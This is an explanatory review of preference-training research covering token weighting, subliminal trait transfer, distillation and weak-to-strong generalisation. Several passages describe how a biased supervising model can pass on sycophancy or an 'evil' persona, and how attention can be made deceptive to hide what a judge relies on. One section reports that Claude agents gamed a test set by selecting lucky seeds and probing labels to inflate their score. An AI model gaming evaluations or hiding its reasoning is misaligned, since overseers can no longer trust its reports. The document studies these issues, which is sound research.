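The Llama exchange is closest to the first row, where the effect is by far the strongest. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests a reason. A trait corresponds to a direction in a model's hidden states, and part of that direction is specific to the model. The part that works on unrelated text, such as numbers, transfers less reliably to a different model.

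Sharing a base model mattered much less when Tang and colleagues trained the model on the supervising model's token probabilities instead of its text. Models with the same base then had no consistent advantage, and a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them, so a model can be a good source and a poor receiver. This is another reason for caution about the exchange, where each direction had a different receiver.

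The closest case to AttentionPO is *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), in which the trained model writes lists of invented words or numbers and a judge that prefers one animal scores them. The trained model never sees any text from the judge, but its preference still shifted towards the judge's animal in 18 of the 46 usable settings. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, because that judge's preference showed up in its scores for different strings.

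The effect is also fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed it in Qwen and Gemma but found almost no effect in Ministral. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when training updates all of a model's parameters instead of a small set of added ones, but Tang and colleagues observed it in that case.

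These experiments are analogous to AttentionPO but do not test it. None of them used attention weights, and in most of them the trained model imitated the supervising model's outputs, which AttentionPO does not require. A test would repeat the exchange with a supervising model as capable as the Instruct model but from another family, aligning the tokens by character as in CTPD. If the SFT model gained as much as it did from the Instruct model, shared ancestry would be irrelevant.

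### What non-negative weights can and cannot do

If the attention does carry over but the supervising model has bad judgement or bad values, the loss limits how much harm this can do. Attention shares can't be negative, so the token weights in Huang and colleagues' loss can change how strongly training encourages or discourages a token, but can't switch one to the other. If the rejected answer contains instructions for a burglary, no choice of weights will make the loss directly encourage those tokens.

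However, the weights can credit the wrong part of the preferred answer. Suppose someone asks whether to put all their savings into one company, and the preferred answer is "Brilliant, ambitious idea! But one company can fail, so spread your savings across many different companies." The labeller chose it for the warning. If each word and punctuation mark counts as a token, the praise has 5 tokens and the warning has 15.

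With uniform weighting, every token has a weight of 1, and the praise gets a quarter of the total. If the supervising model's attention is biased toward flattery, it might put 75% on the praise and 25% on the warning, spread evenly within each part. Each token of praise then gets a weight of $20 \times 0.75/5 = 3$, and each token of the warning gets $20 \times 0.25/15 \approx 0.33$. The label is still correct, no weight is negative and the average is still 1, but training weights each token of "Brilliant, ambitious idea!" nine times as heavily as each token of the warning. Over thousands of pairs like this one, the model being trained would learn to flatter.

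Token weights can distort training even more easily when a phrase occurs in both answers. Suppose both begin with "Great question!". The trained model sees the same text up to that point in each case, so under ordinary DPO the push towards the phrase in the preferred answer exactly cancels the push against it in the rejected one. They should cancel, because the label gives no evidence about a phrase that both answers share. But if the phrase's tokens have a weight of 3 in the preferred answer and 1 in the rejected one, training encourages the phrase with a net weight of 2. (AttentionPO fixes the first token's weight at 1 in all but the shortest answers, so only the tokens after it are affected.) Weights therefore can't reverse the push on a single occurrence of a token, but they can create a net push on a phrase that appears in both answers.

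Attention makes such mistakes likely because attention weights have no sign, so a judge may give flattery a large weight even when it marks the answer down for it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) treats this as a separate problem and calls the missing property "polarity consistency".

### If the supervising model is biased or misaligned

The most worrying evidence comes from a method that changes no labels and uses no negative weights. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an ordinary preference dataset and a supervising model with an instruction $s$, such as a command to reply in Spanish. They score each pair by how much the instruction increases the supervising model's preference for the labelled winner:

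$$\log\frac{P(y_w\mid x,s)}{P(y_l\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{P(y_w\mid x)}{P(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Aden-Ali and colleagues then train another model on the highest-scoring pairs, which amounts to giving those pairs a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The trained model replied in Spanish although the dataset contained no Spanish. They attribute this to almost every pair being very slightly correlated with the instruction, positively or negatively, so that thousands of slight correlations in the same direction add up.

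Hu and colleagues used the same method with more harmful instructions. A supervising model with 1 billion parameters selected 25,000 pairs from 740,000, once when instructed to be extremely sycophantic and once when instructed to be evil. DPO on those pairs made the trained models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on random pairs did. This happened in four unrelated models as well as in the supervising model itself, so choosing a supervising model unrelated to the trained model does not protect against this.

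AttentionPO gives a supervising model less power than selecting the training pairs would. Its weights average 1 in every answer, so it can't discard a pair, and attention has no sign, so it is poorly suited to singling out tokens that favour a trait. AttentionPO also doesn't use the judge's verdict, so a judge can't pass on its traits solely through its choice of the better answer, as biased judges did in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026). Still, the selection results show that training with correct labels and non-negative weights can teach a model something other than what the labellers wanted.

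A supervising model could also do harm by giving too little weight to the tokens that matter. If the preferred answer politely refuses a dangerous request, concentrating the weights on the polite phrases would teach politeness but very little about refusing. The 70-million-parameter oracle in SePO accidentally did this kind of harm when its token choices removed most of the benefit of good labels.

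Checking the supervising model's verdicts would not necessarily reveal any of this. *The elephant in the interpretability room* describes a 2020 method for making attention deceptive. The method trains a model to give little attention to certain tokens, even though its predictions still demonstrably depend on them. Such a model could judge accurately and still supply misleading attention weights.

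Inspecting the weights is a better check, at least for crude biases. Each weight belongs to a visible word, so one could measure how much of the total weight falls on praise in the preferred answers and in the rejected ones. For subtler effects, one could use Hu and colleagues' method, which searches for the system prompt that best fits a set of training data. When applied to the pairs chosen under the evil instruction, it produced a prompt about a malevolent AI that wants others to suffer. The search works with almost any training loss, so one could run it on AttentionPO's weighted loss before training a model with that loss.

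## Does a better supervising model produce a better trained model?

The answer depends on how the supervising model is better. It can write better answers, which AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks measure. It can judge answers better, by agreeing more often with a trusted label or by giving more weight to the words that make an answer good or bad. Its signal can also suit a particular trained model better, for example because the two models phrase things alike. More capable models tend to both write and judge better, so experiments often vary several of these qualities at once.

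### What the token-weighting experiments varied

Huang and colleagues exchanged attention between the Instruct and SFT models. The Instruct model wrote much better answers, but they didn't measure which model judged answers better. The exchange also changed how well the attention fit the model being trained. On most scores, this fit mattered less than which model the attention came from.

Yang and colleagues came closer to varying judgement alone with their SePO oracles, which they used only to score tokens. A larger oracle was probably better at both writing and judging. But when they kept the size fixed and changed the number of preference pairs used for training, the oracles differed mainly in how well they had learned the labellers' preferences. The researchers didn't measure this directly, although they could have checked how often each oracle gave the preferred answer in a new pair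 the higher total score.

In both experiments, results mostly improved as the supervising model got better, and a poor supervising model could produce worse results than uniform weighting, as the SFT model's attention did on Arena-Hard and SePO's smallest oracle did on AlpacaEval. Neither comparison with uniform weighting isolates the effect of the weighting, because the DPO baselines also differed in their settings or their loss. The agreement between the experiments is still some evidence that the supervising model's quality matters, since the two methods use different signals and different model families.

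Some algebra shows how token weights can do harm when every label is correct. Suppose that a unit of weight on token $t$ improves the trained model by a small amount $u^t$, which may be negative. The weights average 1, so the total improvement from an answer of $|y|$ tokens is

$$\sum_t \omega^t u^t = |y|\,\big(\bar u + \rho\,\sigma_\omega\,\sigma_u\big).$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average of $u^t$, $\sigma_\omega$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the weights and of $u^t$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. Uniform weighting gives only the first term. Otherwise, $\rho$ is positive if the supervising model tends to put more weight on tokens with higher $u^t$, and negative if it tends to do the reverse. This correlation matters more when the weights are more uneven.

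AttentionPO's weights are very uneven, with a standard deviation of roughly 4.5 in the Llama data. If $\sigma_u$ is as large as $\bar u$, a correlation of 0.1 raises the total improvement by 45%, and a correlation of −0.1 lowers it by 45%. (This is only an approximation. It ignores interactions between tokens and the extra noise from uneven weights, which can make even random weights worse than uniform ones.)

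The calculation accounts for fit through $u^t$, whose values depend on what the trained model still has to learn. The same weights can therefore have a high $\rho$ for one trained model and a low $\rho$ for another.

### When the trained model has to imitate

A better supervising model less reliably produces a better trained model when the trained model has to copy its supervisor. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions, then fine-tuned five base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each set of answers. Larger supervising models often produced worse trained models than smaller ones from the same family did. For example, Gemma-2-9b was a better supervisor than Gemma-2-27b for almost all of the base models, and Llama-3.1-70B was better than Llama-3.1-405B.

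Xu and colleagues attribute this to poor compatibility, which they measure by the base model's average loss on the supervising model's answers. A high loss means that the base model finds the answers improbable and has to change a lot to reproduce them. They combined compatibility with the answers' average score from a reward model:

$$\text{compatibility-adjusted reward} = \frac{\text{average reward}}{1+3\times\text{average loss}}.$$

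The ranking by this measure had an average correlation of 0.89 with the ranking of the fine-tuned models' results. The best of the three reward models reached 0.87 without any adjustment, while another reached only 0.57, so the choice of reward model mattered more than the adjustment. Answer quality therefore predicted most of the differences between supervising models, but it couldn't explain the reversals within families, where reward usually kept rising with size.

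Xu and colleagues also found that base models learned better from answers written by models in their own family. Gemma-2-2B did best when trained on answers from its own instruction-tuned version, ahead of those from every larger model tested.

Whether a better supervising model helps also depends on the size of the trained model. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, written by either Qwen2.5-72B or Qwen2.5-3B. A 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 16.9% on five benchmarks after training on the larger model's solutions and 20.4% after training on the smaller one's. A 7-billion-parameter model did better with the larger model's solutions, averaging 48.9% compared with 42.3%.

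Only the three smallest models did worse with the larger supervising model, and for one of them the difference was 0.8 points. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer there adds 0.7 points to the average. The evidence for a reversal is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. Mixing solutions from the two supervising models worked better than using either source alone. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.8% when a fifth of the solutions came from the larger model, compared with 39.7% and 39.4% when they all came from one source.

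Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, offer a more precise account. They used distillation for pretraining on ordinary text. Both models ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and the supervising model was sometimes the smaller one. Their law has the form

$$L_{\text{trained}} = L_{\text{sup}} + g(L_{\text{sup}}, N, D).$$

$L_{\text{trained}}$ and $L_{\text{sup}}$ are the trained and supervising models' losses on real text, where lower is better. $N$ is the trained model's size and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The term $g$ is the extra loss from imperfect imitation. It falls as $N$ and $D$ grow, but rises as the supervising model improves, because a better model is harder to copy.

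Suppose improving the supervising model lowers its loss from 2.4 to 2.3. If $g$, the difference between the trained model's loss and the supervising model's loss, rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the trained model's loss falls from 2.50 to 2.45. If $g$ rises to 0.25 instead, the trained model's loss rises to 2.55, so the better supervising model has produced a worse trained model. Busbridge and colleagues call this effect the capacity gap. They found that the supervising model's size and training data affect the trained model only through the supervising model's loss.

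*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports a similar result from pretraining with several sizes of both models. Larger supervising models always helped, but the largest size gap did not always help most. Smaller supervising models still improved the trained model's accuracy on later tasks, although they made an 8-billion-parameter model worse at predicting text like its training data.

Token weighting has no counterpart to $g$, because the trained model never has to reproduce its supervisor's answers or probabilities. It learns from the same preference pairs whatever the size of the model that supplies the weights. Making the supervising model stronger should therefore keep helping beyond the point where it stops helping in distillation. SePO's comparison of oracle sizes can't test this prediction, since even its largest oracle was smaller than the models it supervised. In CTPD, however,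 using only the larger model's weights slightly lowered the average score. Poor fit between the models can still matter if the larger model's weights favour tokens from which the trained model has little to learn.

### On-policy distillation with different supervising models

On-policy distillation also trains a model to imitate its supervisor, but on answers the model wrote itself. Several studies from 2026 each trained the same starting model with different supervisors. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 25.0% on six mathematics benchmarks before training.

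| Supervising model | Its own average (%) | Trained model, ordinary distillation (%) | Trained model, Fang and colleagues' method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.8 | 43.2 | 53.1 |

The larger supervising model scored almost 12 points higher on the benchmarks than the smaller one, but it improved the trained model by only 0.3 points more. MiMo-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model from another developer, raised the same trained model to 50.7% with ordinary distillation. The choice of supervising model clearly mattered, but its size did not reliably predict how much the trained model improved.

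Fang and colleagues think much of the training in ordinary distillation is wasted on style. The supervising and trained models' log-probabilities differed 3.5 times as much on stylistic tokens, such as discourse words and formatting, as on mathematical ones. Larger differences produce larger updates, so training concentrated on the supervising model's writing style. Their method sets the size of each update by how far the trained model has already moved from its pretrained base. It uses the supervising model only to block updates that conflict with the direction that model indicates.

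This problem could affect token weights based on probabilities, since a large difference between two models' probabilities may reflect style instead of quality. AttentionPO doesn't use such differences, but its attention could favour stylistic tokens for other reasons.

Other studies found that a supervising model's similarity to the trained model can matter more than its ability. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B as a supervisor with a model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B's base version. The two supervisors had broadly similar benchmark scores, but the trained model, also a base model, consistently learned more from the second, whose predictions overlapped more with the trained model's from the start.

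The best supervisor can also depend on the size of the trained model. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model received a better training signal from a copy of itself that could see a correct solution than from larger models. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter supervisor gave the best signal on one of the two benchmarks.

Similarity between the supervising model and the trained model is not enough. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested four supervising models on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that success depended on whether the supervising model's token scores distinguished the trained model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The best supervising model was not necessarily the strongest or the easiest to imitate. This finding is the most relevant to token weighting because it concerns how the signal relates to quality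 rather than how easily one model can copy another.

A model that solves problems well can also be a poor supervisor. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* that supervising models were often less accurate when continuing another model's partial solution than when starting from scratch. Reinforcement learning on whole problems made their 4-billion-parameter model a better solver but barely improved its continuations. They therefore trained it to continue partial solutions written by Qwen3-1.7B, then let it take over from Qwen3-1.7B at selected points during distillation. Qwen3-1.7B scored 47.7% on eight benchmarks with this method. It scored 45.4% with a rival method in which the supervising model also took over but had been trained on whole problems.

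In AttentionPO the judge reads finished answers and doesn't have to continue them, so this weakness doesn't apply. But some models' answers may still be harder for a judge to assess than others'.

Confidence is also a poor guide to choosing a supervising model. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) examined a method that picks a supervising model separately for each token and found that favouring the most confident one can select a model that is confidently wrong. Sometimes the trained model then did better on its first attempt but worse when it had several attempts at each problem. A confidently wrong supervising model does less harm in token weighting, because the preference label still decides which answer training favours. But if its attention is also concentrated on a few tokens, $\sigma_\omega$ is large and any mistake in placing the weights does more harm.

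### Why isn't accurate judgement enough?

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied judging ability on its own, using reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They defined accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward does.

Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. If two answers deserve 0.9 and 0.1, a reward model that gives them 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them correctly but provides almost no incentive to prefer one over the other. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance,

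$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

which is how much the scores vary among the answers that the trained model is likely to write. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power of $-1/3$. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum training time rises tenfold.

One experiment tested this by treating an existing reward model as the true reward and training Pythia-2.8B with six substitutes for it. One substitute ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had been compressed to a variance of 0.11. The other five ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the trained model's own answers correctly, but their scores had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The perfectly accurate substitute raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did.

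After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial substitute, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner with the substitutes and could fall as the model exploited their errors.

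In another experiment with four public reward models, the best one depended on which language model was being trained. The same reward model's scores can vary more for one language model than for another, because the variance depends partly on the answers each language model tends to write.

For token weights, the counterpart of reward variance is $\sigma_\omega$, but a low value has a much milder effect. If a judge spreads its attention evenly across tokens, AttentionPO reduces to ordinary DPO and the trained model still learns from the preference labels, whereas it would learn nothing from a reward model that gave every answer the same score.

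SePO doesn't have this protection, because it keeps 30% of the tokens however similar their scores are.

### Learning from two weak answers

A supervising model can be useful in preference training even if its answers are no better than the trained model's. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two answers can be enough to improve the trained model. They removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained the more capable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. DPO raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered it to 56.1.

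The reason is clearest in an artificial test where the only goal was to write more bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards writing three headings, fewer than it already wrote. DPO trained it to prefer more headings, and it went far beyond the number in either example, eventually turning almost every word into a heading. The two controls rule out this being an effect of DPO training in general.

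Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly developed model whose preference data relied on answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and about \$10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. They replaced both with a simple rule: prefer an answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks. The preferred answers had to be roughly as good as those of the model before preference training, but above that minimum, the gap in quality between the two answers mattered most.

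These results are about answers and labels rather than token weights, but part of the reasoning also applies to SePO. Its token scores are also based on a difference, in this case between a small model before and after DPO, so they could point in the right direction even if both versions write poorly. AttentionPO takes its weights from a single model without comparing a weaker version to a stronger one, so Geng and colleagues' results don't predict that a weak judge's attention will be useful.

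### How to test the relation properly

A proper test would separate the three kinds of quality. One could vary judging ability by training copies of a single model to compare answers, each with a different amount of labelled data. One could then measure how often each copy agrees with the labels on new pairs, and check that the copies still write equally good answers.

Agreement with the labels doesn't show whether a judge gives weight to the right tokens, so that must be measured separately. One could insert a factual error at a known place in otherwise good answers and record how much weight the judge gives it. That would give a rough estimate of $\rho$ before any training.

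To vary how well the judge fits the trained model, each judge should supervise at least two models, one from its own family and one from another. Every run should use the same preference pairs, loss and number of updates. None of the models should have written the answers in those pairs, and the judges shouldn't have trained on them. $\beta$ should be tuned as much for uniform weighting as for the other conditions.

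This test should also include the flattened and shuffled weights proposed for the exchange. Each condition needs several training runs, and the results should include answer lengths. Using five or six judges instead of two could show whether the trained models' scores correlate with the judges' agreement with the labels, the weight on the inserted errors, or neither.

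## What is weak-to-strong generalisation, and what has it shown for preference training?

Preference training depends on somebody being able to tell which of two answers is better. People may lose that ability if AI systems become much more capable than humans. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, so their labels would contain many mistakes. A model trained on those labels might use everything it knows about code, or it might learn to write only what its reviewers would approve.

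Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem through an analogy. They replaced the people with a small language model and had it label training data for a much larger one. After training, the larger model was usually more accurate than the small one, and they named this effect weak-to-strong generalisation.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The design uses three models. The weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on true labels. It then labels new examples, some of them incorrectly. The strong student is a larger model trained only on the supervisor's labels. The strong ceiling is a copy of the larger model trained on true labels instead, which shows roughly how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

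The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right on 60% of test examples, the student on 72% and the ceiling on 80%, the student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones. The score is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

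### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the task is to predict which answer people preferred.

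Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination, but the margin varied widely. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, PGR could exceed 40% when the models were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors. On the preference data, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the models were close in size. In the example above, a PGR of 10% would raise the student from 60% to only 62%.

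Some simple changes helped, such as adding a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For the preference data, Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the text of the answers without any labels, which added 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR. Combining this with stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. However, finding that moment requires true labels, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment simulates.

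In these preference experiments, Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the students judged answers as reward models. They did not use those reward models to train a chatbot to write answers.

### Why can a student beat its supervisor?

The proposed explanation is that the student learned most of what it needs during pretraining. For example, a model pretrained on a lot of code probably has some representation of whether a program does what the user asked for. The labels then only have to indicate which of the student's existing representations is relevant.

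Whether weak-to-strong generalisation works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If the supervisor mislabels 40% of examples in no pattern that the student can detect, the simplest rule that fits the labels is the true one. A student that learns this rule will disagree with 40% of its training labels and be right each time. But if the supervisor makes mistakes because it always prefers the longer answer, the student can easily learn that preference too. It will then match the labels more closely but judge the answers less accurately.

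Real supervisors fall somewhere in between. Burns and colleagues found that students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some of the errors. But larger students agreed with the errors less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

Fine-tuning on weak labels also improved the student's internal representations. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the true answer from the student's final hidden states, and it was right 72% of the time on average. After they fine-tuned the student on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. The student's hidden states therefore contained better information about the truth than its own answers did.

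Training the student too much undoes the benefit. With a large gap between the two models, accuracy on the preference data often rose, then began to fall well before the student had seen all the data once. A student that fit unlimited data perfectly would reproduce its supervisor, and PGR would be 0. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about overtraining from theory. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

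The analogy may make the problem look easier than it is. Burns and colleagues point out that the pretraining text contains human-level work on most of these tasks, but a future model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. Future models will also be trained on a great deal of human writing, which may make people's mistakes much easier for them to imitate than a small network's mistakes are for today's models.

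### Claude agents search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study in which AI agents tried to improve on these results. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to pick the better of two chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, then reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about \$18,000.

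Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, though not the one that scored 0.97.

| Method | How it used the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | Gave more weight to labels that agreed with a pattern in the student's hidden states, then adjusted the student so that its verdicts were confident and did not depend on the order of the answers | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimated how likely each label was to be wrong and replaced it with a corrected probability | 0.78 |
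| Overlap density | Kept the half of the labels that best fitted the way the student's hidden states grouped similar examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trained first on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Replaced the weak labels with the student's own predictions for examples it had not trained on, and softened those it learned least from | 0.62 |

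All except the curriculum use the student itself to decide how far to trust the labels. The first and third use an internal signal, which comes from the student's hidden states rather than from the supervisor.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and got a PGR back each time, so they were effectively tuning their methods on the test. Some went further and trained with many random seeds to pick the luckiest, or changed one prediction at a time to learn its true label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. But hundreds of hours of feedback from the same test can inflate a score even without cheating. The curriculum's 0.68 is a reason for suspicion, because one of the researchers' hand-tuned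 methods also relied on training with the supervisor's most confident labels.

The results on other tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues took two methods found on the chat data and applied them to checking mathematics and code, changing only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best result from the hand-tuned methods. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much worse for code.

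A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems was less successful, improving accuracy on a chat preference dataset by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial tested the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it tested the EM method, whose PGR had been 0.78. The best method has therefore not been tested at this scale. Wen and colleagues think the EM method failed because the untrained model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels.

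### One label and one weight per pair

The students so far only learned to judge. Preference training also has to improve the answers a model writes. The most direct approach is to let a weak model label the preference pairs. In an earlier study, Tao and Li trained a small model on a few pairs labelled by people, used it to label the rest, and then trained a larger model on the pairs it had labelled, using DPO.

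Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, pass on one more number with each label. Their weak model gives each answer a score. The answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one, and the pair's loss is multiplied by

$$c = 2\,\sigma(s_w-s_l)-1,$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the two scores. If the scores are equal, $c$ is 0 and the pair has no effect on training. A lead of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a lead of 3 gives 0.91. Every token in the pair shares this weight.

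In the main experiment, the weak model trained on 30% of the human-labelled pairs and labelled the other 70%. The scores below, averaged over three datasets, are how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the answer the same model gave before DPO.

| Weak model | Trained model | Human labels (%) | Weak labels (%) | Weak labels with weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
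| OPT-125M | OPT-13B | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |

Surprisingly, weak labels can match or beat human ones even though the weak models agreed with the human label on only 63% to 69% of pairs in the dialogue data. A plausible explanation is that human labels are noisy, and a small model that has learned only the clearest patterns in them may label more consistently than the people did. Discounting the pairs the model is unsure about would then remove many of its mistakes.

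But the measure may also favour the weak labels. Before DPO, each large model was fine-tuned on the answers its labels marked as preferred, so the models trained on weak labels had a different starting point from those trained on human labels. If Afzali and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point, as their description suggests, a worse start would make a high score easier to get. They also ran each experiment only once, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than 3 points. The evidence is enough to show that weak labels can be useful, but not that they are better than human labels.

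### Do weak preference labels work on other datasets?

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether students learn to judge answers in general or only pick up patterns specific to one dataset. Each strong student learned from its weak supervisor's probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the first answer is better. The supervisors were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and each supervised an 8-billion-parameter reward model from its own family. Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student on one dataset and also tested it on the other two of the same kind.

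One study concludes that a student can look successful on familiar data and still fail to transfer what it has learned. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on that dataset and by 5.8 points on a second, but by only 0.6 points on a third. To reduce this problem, the researchers added a penalty for moving the student's last-layer hidden states away from those of a frozen copy, which raised the gain on the third dataset to 4.4 points.

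Le and colleagues' results are more encouraging than this conclusion. With ordinary training on weak labels, the student was more accurate than its supervisor in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. It did worse than its supervisor on its own dataset in 3 of 12 cases, so failure was more common on familiar data. They also estimate that weak labels account for only 1.15 points of the students' average shortfall of 6.4 points on unfamiliar datasets, so most of the shortfall would remain even if the labels were perfect.

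The study also shows that PGR can be misleading when there is almost no gap to recover. When the Qwen models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, the student beat its supervisor by 0.82 points and had a PGR of about 1,000%, because the ceiling was only about 0.08 points better than the supervisor.

### Passing on a change instead of a verdict

Three other methods are called weak-to-strong although the weak model supplies no labels. They compare the weak model before and after some training and pass the difference on to the strong model. They start from the log-probability ratio between the two versions, which SePO also uses to select tokens.

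The change that training makes to a weak model can be more useful to a stronger model than the weak model itself. Suppose the answer to a question is a single word, A or B, and A is better. Training raises the weak model's probability of A from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of B from 0.8 to 0.6, so the weak model improves but still prefers B. The stronger model already gives A a probability of 0.7. If it imitated the trained weak model, that probability would drop to 0.4. If it applied the same change instead, it would multiply its probability of A by 2 and that of B by 0.75, which gives 1.4 and 0.225. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.86 and 0.14.

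### WSPO matches the size of the change

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to whole answers. They first train a weak model with DPO and record how much this changes the log-probability of each answer in a dataset. The strong model then learns to make a matching change. For an answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{weak}}^{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{weak}}^{\text{before}}(y)}\right)^2.$$

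The first logarithm is the change in the strong model, and the second is the change in the weak one. The strong model needs no preference pairs because it learns the preferences only from what the weak model learned. If the weak model became less likely to write an answer, the strong model also becomes less likely to write it, whatever the answer's label.

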